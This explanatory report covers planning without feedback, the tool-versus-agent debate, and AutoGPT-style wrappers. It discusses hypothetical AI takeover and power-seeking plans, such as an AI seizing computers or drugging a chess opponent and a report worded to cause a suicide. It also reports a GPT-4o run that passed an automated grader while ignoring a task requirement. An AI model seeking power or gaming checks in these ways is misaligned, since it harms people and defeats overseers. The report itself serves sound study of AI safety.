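# Executing a machine-generated plan without feedback, compared with an acting agent

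## What does it mean to carry out a plan without feedback?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance how to get from a given situation to a goal. A planner is a program that does this, and its output is a plan, a description of steps written before execution begins. *Deterministic Planning*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023), defines the simplest form of planning as finding a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Something else, which this report calls the executor, may then carry out the steps. The executor could be a short script, a robot, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) or a person with a list.

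Carrying out a plan without feedback means that nothing observed during execution changes which steps follow. This is called open-loop execution, as opposed to closed-loop execution, in which observations affect later steps. The terms come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes. The "loop" is the circuit from an action out into the world and back through sensors to the next action. A forum post, *Feedback is central to agency*, gives the example of a car that must travel between two precisely known places along a precisely known trajectory. Such a car can run open-loop on hardcoded turns. It arrives if the road is exactly as the programmer assumed, and otherwise it runs off the road.

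This question matters beyond robotics because people have proposed separating planning from acting as a safety measure. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and some alternatives, whereas the agent executes the action. If that difference holds up, people could use a very capable AI without an autonomous agent, because a human would read the plan and decide what to do with it. Armstrong thinks the gain in safety is slight, and other critics hold that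 a planner needs only a few lines of code around it to become an agent. As Karnofsky words it, the agent calculates once and then executes, without observing what follows, so a system that blindly runs its own fixed plan is already an agent by his definition.

### An agent that closes its eyes

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook, Russell and Norvig (2021) describe a tourist in the Romanian city of Arad who holds a nonrefundable ticket for a flight out of Bucharest the next day. The tourist, whom they call a problem-solving agent, goes through four phases. First, the agent adopts the goal of reaching Bucharest. Second, it describes the problem in a form it can reason about, where the only relevant fact is the current city and the only actions are drives to a neighbouring city. Third, before moving, it searches by simulating sequences of drives on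 its map until one reaches Bucharest, for example through Sibiu and Fagaras. Finally, it executes that sequence one drive at a time.

Russell and Norvig point out that an agent can ignore its percepts (what its sensors deliver) while it executes a plan, which they compare to "closing its eyes". The plan is guaranteed to reach the goal only if the environment is fully observable (the agent can tell what state things are in), deterministic (each action has exactly one possible outcome) and known (the agent has a correct model of what its actions do). Poole and Mackworth make similar assumptions for deterministic planning, and add that there is only one agent and that no outside events interfere. Where the model might be wrong, or an action might have more than one outcome, Russell and Norvig recommend monitoring the percepts. They also mention plans with branches, for example for a driver who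 may come to a "road closed" sign.

They still call the blind traveller an agent, and their general definition allows it. They define an agent as something that receives percepts, performs actions, and implements a function f from percept sequences to actions. After percepts p₁, …, pₜ, the agent performs the action f(p₁, …, pₜ). While it carries out a plan a₁, …, aₙ without feedback, f(p₁, …, pₜ) = aₜ whatever the percepts were. The action depends only on the number of steps taken so far, but f is still a function from percept sequences to actions, as the definition requires.

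The label also seems natural in the Romanian case because the tourist can look around before and after carrying out a plan. It knew that it was in Arad, so it had looked around before planning, and it can do so again on arrival. *Problem-solving agents*, a lecture slide from the National University of Singapore, explains that the textbook's simple program for such an agent takes planned actions from a queue one at a time, without recomputation, and works out new moves only when the queue is empty. The same system therefore plans and acts, and it runs open-loop for stretches at a time. If a separate script carries out the plan instead, the planner takes no action in the world and the script has no percepts to ignore. It is then much less obvious that either of them, or the pair, is an agent.

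### Rules instead of lists

A plan can be a list of actions, but it can also be a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation or for every history of observations. In *8.1 Motivation*, part of his textbook on planning algorithms, LaValle (2020) argues that most problems in the physical world need something like a policy, because nobody can fully predict a robot's future states. *Defining a plan*, another part of the book, defines a policy as a function π: X → U, where X is the set of states and U is the set of actions. If the right action also depends on how many steps have gone by, the function takes the stage number k as well, so that u = π(x, k). An ordinary list of K steps is the special case in which the action depends only on k.

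A designer can fill in every entry of a policy before anything runs, but executing it is still closed-loop because the executor observes the current state at every step and looks up what to do. A plan can therefore be complete in advance and still use feedback, although a fixed list of actions is complete in advance and uses none. A list with a few branches lies between a fixed list and a full policy.

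A planner can produce a policy even when its model contains no uncertainty. LaValle describes a practice, taken from control theory, in which such a plan still covers states that the model predicts will never occur, in case the robot strays into one. When outcomes are unpredictable, a reader can learn less from the plan alone. LaValle (2020), in *10.1.3 A Plan and Its Execution*, observes that the same plan started from the same state can then lead to different futures, which is why he defines the plan separately from its execution. The separation hardly matters for a fixed list of actions in a perfectly predictable world, since anyone who knows the starting state and the list can work out everything that will happen.

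### A trip in five steps

Booking a trip makes a convenient running example, since it involves money, other people's computers and steps that depend on one another. A user asks a planner to book a trip, and the planner writes:

1. Find a flight.
2. Reserve it.
3. Pay for it.
4. Book a hotel.
5. Send the itinerary to the traveller.

The planner cannot know which flight the search will find, so the second step in this list has to refer to "the flight found in step 1", and the executor fills in the flight when it reaches that step. Whether this counts as feedback depends on the definition. For LaValle, a plan uses feedback if its actions depend on information gathered during execution, and reserving flight 212 instead of flight 430 does depend on such information. Under the definition of open-loop execution given above, the plan is still open-loop, because the search result affects the details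 of a step but not the choice or order of steps. The reservation follows the search and the payment follows the reservation whichever flight is found. This definition is more useful here, since hardly any plan for getting things done on a computer would be open-loop under LaValle's.

Suppose the bank declines the card at step 3. What happens next depends on how the designer has connected the planner to the executor. The four main arrangements range from no feedback to feedback at every step.

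The simplest plan is a fixed list of steps that the executor runs to the end. For example, if the payment for a flight fails, the script still books the hotel and sends the traveller an itinerary for the unpaid flight. Russell and Norvig touch on the same weakness when they discuss travel-planning websites. They say a really good one should include contingency plans for a delayed flight and a missed connection.

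A more careful designer adds checks, and the script stops if one fails. After the payment step, it tests whether the bank has returned a confirmation number. If there is none, the script halts and reports the problem. The traveller has no hotel and a reservation that will lapse, but the script doesn't send out a misleading itinerary. Strictly speaking, this is feedback, because an observation now decides whether the later steps happen. But a check can only cut the plan short. With a check after each step, the executor will carry out the first one, two, three or four steps, or all five, and anyone who reads the plan beforehand can see all of these possible runs.

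With replanning, the executor responds to a failed check by calling the planner again and passing on what has happened since the last plan, such as a flight being reserved or a card being declined. The planner might then write a new plan that starts by trying a second card, or one that drops the flight and looks for a train. The executor can then carry out steps that were not in the original plan, and a person who approved that plan has not approved those steps. Depending on the design, the executor may call the planner only when something goes wrong, at fixed points, or after every step.

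In the last arrangement, the system chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, and there may not be a list of steps at all. The planner receives the goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns one step. It searches for flights, sees the results, and picks the next step. It learns of the declined card in the same way, from the result of a step. Replanning after every step and keeping only the first step of each new plan is nearly equivalent, so there is no sharp boundary between a system that replans very often and one that never plans more than one step ahead.

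### Two short programs

The two ends of this range fit into a few lines each. Here is the fixed list:

```
plan = planner(goal, situation)
for step in plan:
    carry_out(step)
```

And here is the system that chooses as it goes:

```
history = [situation]
repeat:
    step = planner(goal, history)
    if step == "finished": stop
    result = carry_out(step)
    add step and result to history
```

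Both programs contain a loop, but they differ in where they call the planner. The first, which executes a plan, calls it once before the loop begins, while the second, the acting agent, calls it inside the loop. If the trip goes smoothly, the agent makes six calls: one for each of the five steps and one that returns "finished".

Moving the planner call inside the loop would change little by itself. Suppose the second program discarded the results and gave the planner only the goal, the starting situation and the current step number. A planner that always returns the same output for the same input could then produce the same five steps in the same order. Execution would still happen without feedback, and it would use more computation. The call inside the loop makes a difference because it passes the history to the planner. In the first program, the planner has finished before `carry_out` runs,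 so it never receives the results.

Both programs also call `carry_out(step)`, which can itself involve feedback. Russell and Norvig treat a drive from Arad to Sibiu as a single action because a driver of average skill can manage it without further planning, but that driver watches the road the whole way. LaValle's textbook makes this idea precise in its part on *Planning with motion commands*, which describes an open-loop plan π = (μ₁, …, μₖ) of k motion commands. The sequence of commands is predictable, although the robot's exact path is not. Each command must end in a condition from which the next can start, but may involve any amount of sensing and correction along the way. Booking a flight on a website is similar, since pages may fail to load and forms may need a second attempt. An execution is therefore open-loop or closed-loop only at a particular level of description. The trip list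 can be open-loop at the level of its five steps even though each step uses feedback.

### Which of these is an "agent"?

People who build software on top of language models mostly use the word "agent" for the second program. The developer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of the term on his weblog, settled in 2025 on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a function, such as a flight search or a payment, that the model can ask the surrounding software to run. A model that only writes the five-step list does not meet this definition, because a script calls the tools. It could well meet OpenAI's definition, also in Willison's collection, of an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user, since the traveller still gets a booked trip if the payment goes through.

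Academic usage is broader still. Poole and Mackworth, in *2.1 Agents and Environments*, count a dog, a worm, a corporation and a lamp among the things that can be agents, and there is no obvious reason to leave out a script that books hotels. A textbook author and a software developer could therefore agree on everything that happened when a fixed list of steps ran, yet disagree about whether they had seen an agent, simply because they define the word differently. Karnofsky's proposal depends on the more substantial question of whether keeping the planner out of the loop changes what the whole system can do and how well people can control it.

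## Why do some people say that a planner plus a loop is already an agent?

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by features such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In the part of his critique that another forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argues that a much more capable AI could work the same way, and that people should expect it to, since practically all software already did. The idea goes back to a discussion between Karnofsky and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn that began with a phone call in May 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

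The proposal works only if programmers can separate the code that calculates the best action from the code that executes it. Karnofsky argues that they can in most or all modern software, and that they can then replace the instruction to execute the action with one to display it. Some people objected that a planner would need to act just to gather information. He replies that a tool works with the data it has and, if more data would help, displays a suggestion for collecting it. He also allows that people might stop reviewing these suggestions once they have seen the collection work as intended. Each review they drop moves the system a little closer to a closed loop.

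In his discussion with Tallinn he wrote the idea out as a short program. Stripped of detail, it looks like this:

```
for action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = utility(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far: best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Here `predict` estimates what an action would lead to, and `utility` scores how well that outcome fits the user's request. Replacing `report` with `carry_out` in the last line produces what Karnofsky calls an agent. The separation therefore lets programmers turn a tool into an agent as easily as the reverse. A commenter under the repost illustrated this with a mock program that reports its best action for achieving world peace and prompts the user to press Enter. In the comment's scenario, only crickets remain two years later.

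Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), but his claim is more guarded than the slogan that a planner is already an agent. He calls the proposed system a "planning Oracle" and leaves open whether it is the best design. He argues that building one safely would take much the same skills as building an agent, because both need a model of the world, a model of the user and a search through possible actions. The search is harder than it looks in the short program. Even Google Maps does not check every route, and a planner that settles for a good answer will return one that depends on its search method as well as on the user's request. Researchers took about thirty years to find a computer method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves. Yudkowsky writes that a planner that improved on such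 results would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

Yudkowsky also thinks that `report` hides a great deal. If someone had asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommended a move, the full answer would have been a tree of billions of move sequences. A designer might then require the planner to choose plans that people can understand, but this can go wrong too. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system, which only displays text, reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky uses the story to illustrate what a badly specified objective might lead to. It also shows that a report is itself an action if the program chooses the wording for its effect on the reader.

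### The planner that solves hypothetical problems

In September 2021, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long text conversation moderated by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ngo suggested a system that writes plans for people to look at and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans. He said that if a superintelligence designs tiny machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

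Ngo then refined the example to a planner that receives a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and returns a plan that would reach the goal from there. This planner reasons about consequences, but it isn't trying to bring anything about in its actual situation. In his later summary, Ngo described this as consequentialist reasoning by something that is not itself a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its own actions for their results. Yudkowsky accepted that the description was coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer, although he doubted that ordinary training would produce one. But he replied that if someone gave it the real world as its "hypothetical" situation, it would become the dangerous kind of system without any internal change.

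Soares then raised an objection he expected from readers, that the planner only outputs descriptions of plans, whereas the dangerous system executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference but added, in a famous phrase, that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous system, and so is liable to be dangerous in many ways itself. (A shell is the program through which a user types commands to an operating system.)

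People disagree about what the line would do. Soares had just contrasted describing with executing, so the natural reading is that the line is a command that carries out the plan. In Ngo's summary of the conversation, the line instead gives the planner the current state of the world. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines asking a perfect text predictor to describe what a malevolent superintelligence would do next. The predictor must contain an accurate model of such an agent to answer correctly, and he takes the missing line to be whatever connects that model to an output device. A planner that works on invented problems would need both the real situation as input and something to carry out its output.

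People also tend to use the phrase for three separate claims: that a planner is easy to convert into an agent, that a planner and its executor together already make up an agent, and that a plan can be dangerous no matter who executes it. These claims rest on different premises, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

### Is a planner a small edit away from an agent?

The claim about conversion has three premises:

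1. Finding steps that would reach a goal in the real world is the hard part of acting well.
2. A capable planner already does this part.
3. The code that carries out the steps is short and easy to write.

*Conclusion:* a planner is a small edit away from being an agent.

A loop that runs a fixed list of steps is easy to write. The program that ran the five-step trip plan was three lines long, but it works through the list whether or not the bank accepts the card. To get an acting agent, someone has to pass the results back to the planner, and the planner has to be able to use them. It must recognise from an error message that the payment failed and find a sensible way to continue from a half-booked trip. Karnofsky's program could not do this as written, because its `data` never change. If someone called it again after the card was declined, it would recommend the same payment.

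The extra code for replanning may still be short. A language model accepts almost any text, so a programmer can add the error message to the next request with a line or two. Whether this produces a workable new plan depends on the model. The third premise is therefore about right for both kinds of loop, but the second is more demanding than it looks, because a model that plans well from the start of a task may not recover well after something goes wrong. Both loops also need passwords, a payment card and a machine to run on, and the owner of these can refuse to supply them.

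Even a planner that would be easy to convert into an agent poses no new danger until it is converted. Alexander notes that the planner in the 2021 conversation is not trying to add the missing line to itself, which he considers less bad than many other scenarios. He says Yudkowsky worries that training might connect the agent inside the text predictor by accident. Developers repeatedly adjust a model towards whatever scores well, so this could happen if the agent would score better than the predictor.

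Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, took the opposite side in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and defended planning as a bounded service. A person requests a plan for a particular task, and the service ends when the plan is delivered. Drexler's point is that nobody has to wrap the service in a loop, even though somebody could. Alexander writes that Drexler's argument for tools convinced him when he first read it, but that he was no longer convinced after reading Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 conversation. He thinks one strong reason for doubt is that even if careful people use only tools, someone else will build an agent.

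Alexander uses "tool" for a system that does one specific thing well, such as a chess engine, whereas Karnofsky used it for a system that reports instead of executing. A planner that can plan about anything but only reports is a tool in Karnofsky's sense but not in Alexander's. The difference matters for the small edit of adding `carry_out`, because a chess engine with that edit only moves chess pieces, while a general planner with it might do anything its owner's accounts allow.

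### Do the planner and its executor form an agent together?

The claim about the pair needs only two premises:

1. An agent is anything that selects actions for their expected effect on a goal and brings those actions about.
2. The planner selects the actions, and the executor brings them about.

*Conclusion:* planner and executor together are an agent, even if neither of them is one alone.

Yudkowsky's question about the retyped DNA sequences lends support to this view, and so does *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern. Gwern observes there that a route planner such as Google Maps matters only because people drive its routes. When enough of them do, it changes traffic across a whole city, and the drivers become "appendages" of the program. Soares goes further in notes he added to the 2021 conversation. He counts even an AI and a group of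 people who replan together as a single "plan" in the sense that worries him, as long as the arrangement works.

If the executor is a script, the planner and executor together count as an agent under Karnofsky's own definition. This is true whether the pair runs a fixed list of steps or replans after every step. That is a reason not to rely heavily on this conclusion, since the two kinds of pair behave quite differently once a payment fails, and only the pair with a fixed list keeps to steps that a person could have approved beforehand.

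The second premise is doubtful when a human carries out the plan. Someone who reads the trip plan may refuse to pay for the flight, pick a cheaper hotel or decide to stay at home. She then does some of the selecting, and the goal is at least partly her own. The premise holds for her only to the extent that she follows the plan without judging it. Gwern expects people to move toward doing so, because they check a system's answers less as they use and trust it more. A cook who follows an old recipe exactly likewise forms a kind of agent with its long-dead author. That description is coherent, but it doesn't help predict what will happen if the oven breaks.

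### Does the danger lie in the choice of plan?

The claim about danger is the most ambitious, and it does not depend on whether anyone calls the planner an agent:

1. A plan that would achieve something hard in the real world has to overcome many obstacles, and acquiring resources and power helps with most of them.
2. Human values are complicated, so most plans that would work disregard them.
3. A planner selects plans by whether they would work.
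4. A harmful plan does its harm whoever carries it out.

*Conclusion:* the danger lies in which plan the planner selects, and removing its ability to act does not remove the danger.

Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents this argument as a dialogue based on his real conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth. The Wentworth character imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Before anyone has chosen or done anything, most of the plans near the top already involve gaining power in ways that are unfriendly to people, because power is useful and human values take a lot of information to specify. An AI that only outputs plans has to search the same list as an AI that acts. He says people are mistaken when they locate the problem in the AI that decides and does things rather than in the difficulty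 of the search.

Soares gives a more down-to-earth example in his notes to the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He imagines a plan for founding a company that would bring its user wealth and acclaim almost every time, whatever the competition did. Such a plan must include ways to notice trouble and get back on course, perhaps including ways to find and exploit competitors' weak points. Soares finds it frightening even if no agent-like system wrote it. But a plan that can correct for trouble in this way is a conditional plan or a policy rather than a fixed list of steps, and its executor has to keep watching to use it. Soares himself says it is more realistic to imagine a system that replans as it goes.

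This limits the fourth premise. A fixed list of steps can still do terrible harm if one of them is to release a pathogen. But a system that only executes the list cannot respond when someone tries to stop it, except in ways that the planner foresaw and wrote in. Some of the danger that Soares describes therefore depends on feedback.

Commenters on the dialogue also questioned how much it matters that good plans are rare. One pointed out that picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information if 1% of plans are good and 33 bits if only one in ten billion is, which he did not see as a difference in kind. He proposed training a model to imitate human judgements of plans, then searching for plans that the model rated highly. Another commenter objected that if each judgement took ten hours of thought, judging a hundred million plans would take around 100,000 years. The first replied that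 people can compare two bad plans and say which is better, as they did in an experiment that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. He estimated the true requirement at between 1,000 and 100,000 bits and still expected the method to scale, but the other commenter remained unconvinced. Raemon worried instead that such training might favour plans that merely look reasonable, in which case much depends on whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one by reading it.

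### The chess objection

Ngo replied to the dialogue by asking what would happen if one replaced "cure cancer" throughout with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", then with writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and so on up to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure every time, but it fails for chess, since chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without seizing any power. Ngo was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. However, the dialogue gives no reason to think that curing cancer is more like that than like chess. He added that people are badly adapted to many kinds of abstract thought, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess, and that systems much less agentic than people might beat them at curing cancer too.

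One answer was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and building a billion-dollar company is hard and connected to everything else. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level, and not at tasks half or ten times as tricky. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but proposed that building a company that sells a real product against established competitors must be beyond it, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general.

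Others pointed out that programmers can describe the whole space of chess moves, and a chess program searches nothing else. A person who had to win at chess by any available means would buy a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rather than study the game. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful AI with no goal except beating the grandmaster might collect computers, protect its servers or drug its opponent. Ngo agreed about that AI but thought it beside the point. A very intelligent and very agentic system would misbehave on almost any task, so its behaviour reveals little about the first system able to do a particular task. He wanted to know whether that first system would have to be agentic at all.

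I think Ngo's objection succeeds against the general argument, because a planner can do a task beyond human ability while considering only positions on a board. The claim about danger still stands where the planner must consider people, money and institutions, and how widely it applies depends on what the planner searches through. For example, a trip planner that considers everything a computer can do might propose cancelling a stranger's reservation to free a seat on a full plane, which a planner that can only combine listed flights and hotels would never do.

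Soares gave a different reply, which applies directly to open-loop execution. Even in chess, he pointed out, no planner can state all its moves at the start, because the right move depends on what the opponent does and a list of every possibility would be far too long. Scientific research is harder still, since an unexpected result may call for new concepts as well as a different next experiment. A planner facing such a problem has four possible outcomes: it finds no plan, it runs out of time and memory, it returns a plan that includes running another reasoning system during execution, or it asks for observations as they come in and suggests one step at a time. In the third case, people have to worry about the other reasoning system. In the fourth, Soares thinks little remains of the original idea except the reassuring word "oracle". He did allow that a very large amount of fast trial and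 error might find a cure for cancer without such a reasoner in the plan.

Several commenters tested this by asking whether a book could enable a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The most promising method was to look for lines of play in which Carlsen's replies are nearly forced, so that the book needs few branches. But even if each of 40 replies is 98% predictable, the whole line will go as planned in only about 45% of games. One commenter used records of past games to follow the most predictable replies through an actual opening, and found that the chance of still being on the expected path fell to about 20% after six moves. The person who had suggested forcing lines gave up on them. Soares conceded that he had oversimplified, since general advice can compress a chess plan to some degree without containing a full reasoner.

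This also weakens the claim that a planner is one line of code away from an agent. For a task full of surprises, adding only an executor helps a user very little. The system is effective because it returns observations to the planner, and Karnofsky's original program has no step that does this.

### Will users add the loop anyway?

Gwern argues that people will let AIs act, whatever the risks, because an AI that acts is worth more to them. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination and would rather not drive. He also appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the overall speed unless the supervisor is removed.

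As the machine improves, the supervisor may start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, he writes, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. He sees a similar pressure on the US military, which has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones.

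Gwern's argument from speed applies mainly to supervision at every step, and open-loop execution avoids much of the delay. Suppose that each of the trip's five steps takes the computer one second and that a person needs a minute to approve anything. Approving every step makes the whole process take just over five minutes, whereas approving the plan once makes it take 65 seconds. A business in a hurry could therefore keep its human reviewer and give up feedback. The reason to move to a replanning agent is that it can respond to the declined card and anything else the plan failed to anticipate.

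Gwern's second argument is that acting also makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next or when to stop will often learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever it is given. He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also covers only performance, so it gives no reason to think that an agent that could hold back would do so when its user needed it to.

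In 2023 a forum user asked how these forecasts had turned out, in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which answer questions and leave people to act, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because companies were making these systems agentic as fast as they could. A commenter replying to the same question on another forum thought both had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than supporters of tools expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the commenter, who had expected such general ability to require agency.

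That verdict described the chatbots of the time, and it weakens Gwern's argument about intelligence more than his argument about economics. By then, Gwern had drawn a different lesson from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had learned only to predict text, but it could imitate agents well enough to persuade him that a tool might pick up agency from its training data. Meanwhile, users added the loop with AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out its suggestions. AutoGPT became popular in 2023, and the definition of an agent that Willison settled on two years later includes the loop.

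## What did AutoGPT and later wrappers show about adding a loop?

AutoGPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, appeared within days of each other in spring 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model both used. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces AutoGPT to Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh who put it online on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created BabyAGI after noticing people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder". Developers call such programs wrappers because they are ordinary code around a model. They were an early practical test of the claim that a planner is a small edit away from an agent.

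### How the two programs worked

AutoGPT first assembled a long prompt, the model's input text, which a developer reconstructed in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* on OpenAI's forum. The prompt contained a role, a numbered list of goals, a warning that short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, and twenty commands. The commands let the model search Google, read a web page, write a file, run a Python program, post a tweet, start a second model as an assistant, or declare the task complete. The model had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning, a bulleted long-term plan, some self-criticism and a single command. The wrapper ran that command, added the result to the next prompt, and asked the model which command to use next. Users could approve each command by typing "y", or approve several in advance.

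The developer tried this by hand, copying text to and from GPT-4, with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. The model's first plan was to research the meanings of flowers, think of ideas, outline one, draft it, edit it, make a cover image and tweet the story. Its first command was a Google search. When the search returned a list of rose colours and their meanings, the model rewrote the plan without the research step and chose its next command. AutoGPT therefore replanned after every step, and each plan committed it only to the next command.

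BabyAGI kept an explicit list of tasks instead. Nakajima's published script had 105 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines, and its loop looked roughly like this:

```
tasks = [first_task]
repeat:
    task = remove the first item from tasks
    result = model("do this task", objective, task, related_results)
    save task and result
    tasks = tasks + model("what else needs doing?", objective, result, tasks)
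    tasks = model("put these in order", objective, tasks)
```

The same model did the task, proposed new tasks and sorted the list. A database stored the results and supplied the relevant ones for later tasks.

Both programs fed results back to the model and could change later steps in response, so neither was an open-loop executor. But a result did not always contain information about the world. Kahn notes that Nakajima's original version did not act on the model's responses, so the "result" of a task was just more text. If the list had included paying for a flight, the model might have written that it had paid, and the next tasks would have assumed a payment that never happened. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to running the program with LangChain's software for linking model calls, warns that without tools the program produces a list of tasks but no concrete results.

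AutoGPT had tools and could still go wrong in a similar way. To choose among eight story ideas, the model wrote a Python program with its own ratings already filled in. The program could only return the idea the model had rated highest.

### Why the first loops disappointed

Users soon reported that AutoGPT got stuck repeating itself, sometimes for a whole night. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, a post on the software company Jina AI's blog, Xiao (2023) blames the small set of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem down into them. Limited memory probably made this worse, since a model may well repeat an attempt that is no longer in its prompt. The developer on OpenAI's forum also found that the wrapper wasted prompt space by including each of the model's replies twice. When the model started an assistant to think of story ideas, the wrapper did not pass on the search results about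 flowers.

These loops were also expensive. Xiao assumed that every call would fill GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). At that rate, one step cost 28.8 cents, and a small task of 50 steps cost $14.40. AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps for reuse, so a user who paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay again for a Thanksgiving one. A script, by contrast, can rerun a written plan without calling the planner again, as long as nothing important has changed. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk of such programs was accidentally running up large charges.

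More systematic tests of the loops also gave poor results. *GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people, such as adding up a restaurant chain's food sales from a spreadsheet. People answered 92% correctly. AutoGPT's results were disappointing even compared with those of GPT-4 alone. According to figures in *Eliza* (2025), a paper about a later agent system, AutoGPT scored 15% on the easiest questions and GPT-4 scored 10%, but on the middle level AutoGPT scored 0.6% and GPT-4 scored 1.9%. Neither answered any of the hardest questions.

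This comparison doesn't show that feedback is useless. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT did poorly partly because of how it prompted GPT-4. GPT-4 did better when a person chose its tools, and in those runs it sometimes backtracked or reworded a search after an unsatisfying result.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, studied longer tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude model. Each wrapper gave the model its goal and the history of its thoughts, actions and results, then carried out the next action the model chose. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often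 proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties that came up.

OpenAI found a similar pattern a year later with GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model failed all 100 attempts at tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented server, although it usually completed some of the steps. In one run it started a web server with the right interface but ignored the requirement that a language model produce the answers. The automated grader passed the run, and OpenAI caught the failure only by checking the run manually.

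### A hundred lines of Python

By 2025 some very simple wrappers were working well. One was mini-SWE-agent, released by the team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in software projects. Its core loop is about 100 lines long, according to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a programmer's account of the code. The loop prompts the model for an action, finds a command in its reply, runs the command, returns the output and repeats. The only tool is bash, a widely used shell, which the model can use to do most of what AutoGPT's twenty commands did.

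The project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, counts another 100 lines for the connection to the model, the environment and the starting script. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by people, in this wrapper. That figure needs some caution because an audit published by OpenAI in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The audit also found faulty tests, which reject correct solutions, in at least 59% of the 138 difficult problems it examined. The length of the wrapper does not explain why mini-SWE-agent was useful when BabyAGI was not, because the two loops are about equally long.

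In 2025, the developer Geoffrey Huntley described "Ralph", a one-line shell loop that starts a coding agent with a file of instructions, waits for it to finish, then starts it again with the same file. Each new run gets information about the previous one only from the project's files. Feedback therefore passes through the files instead of an ever-longer prompt, which avoids one of AutoGPT's problems. The single line makes the system look slightly simpler than it is, because the coding agent contains a loop of its own.

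METR has since measured progress with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

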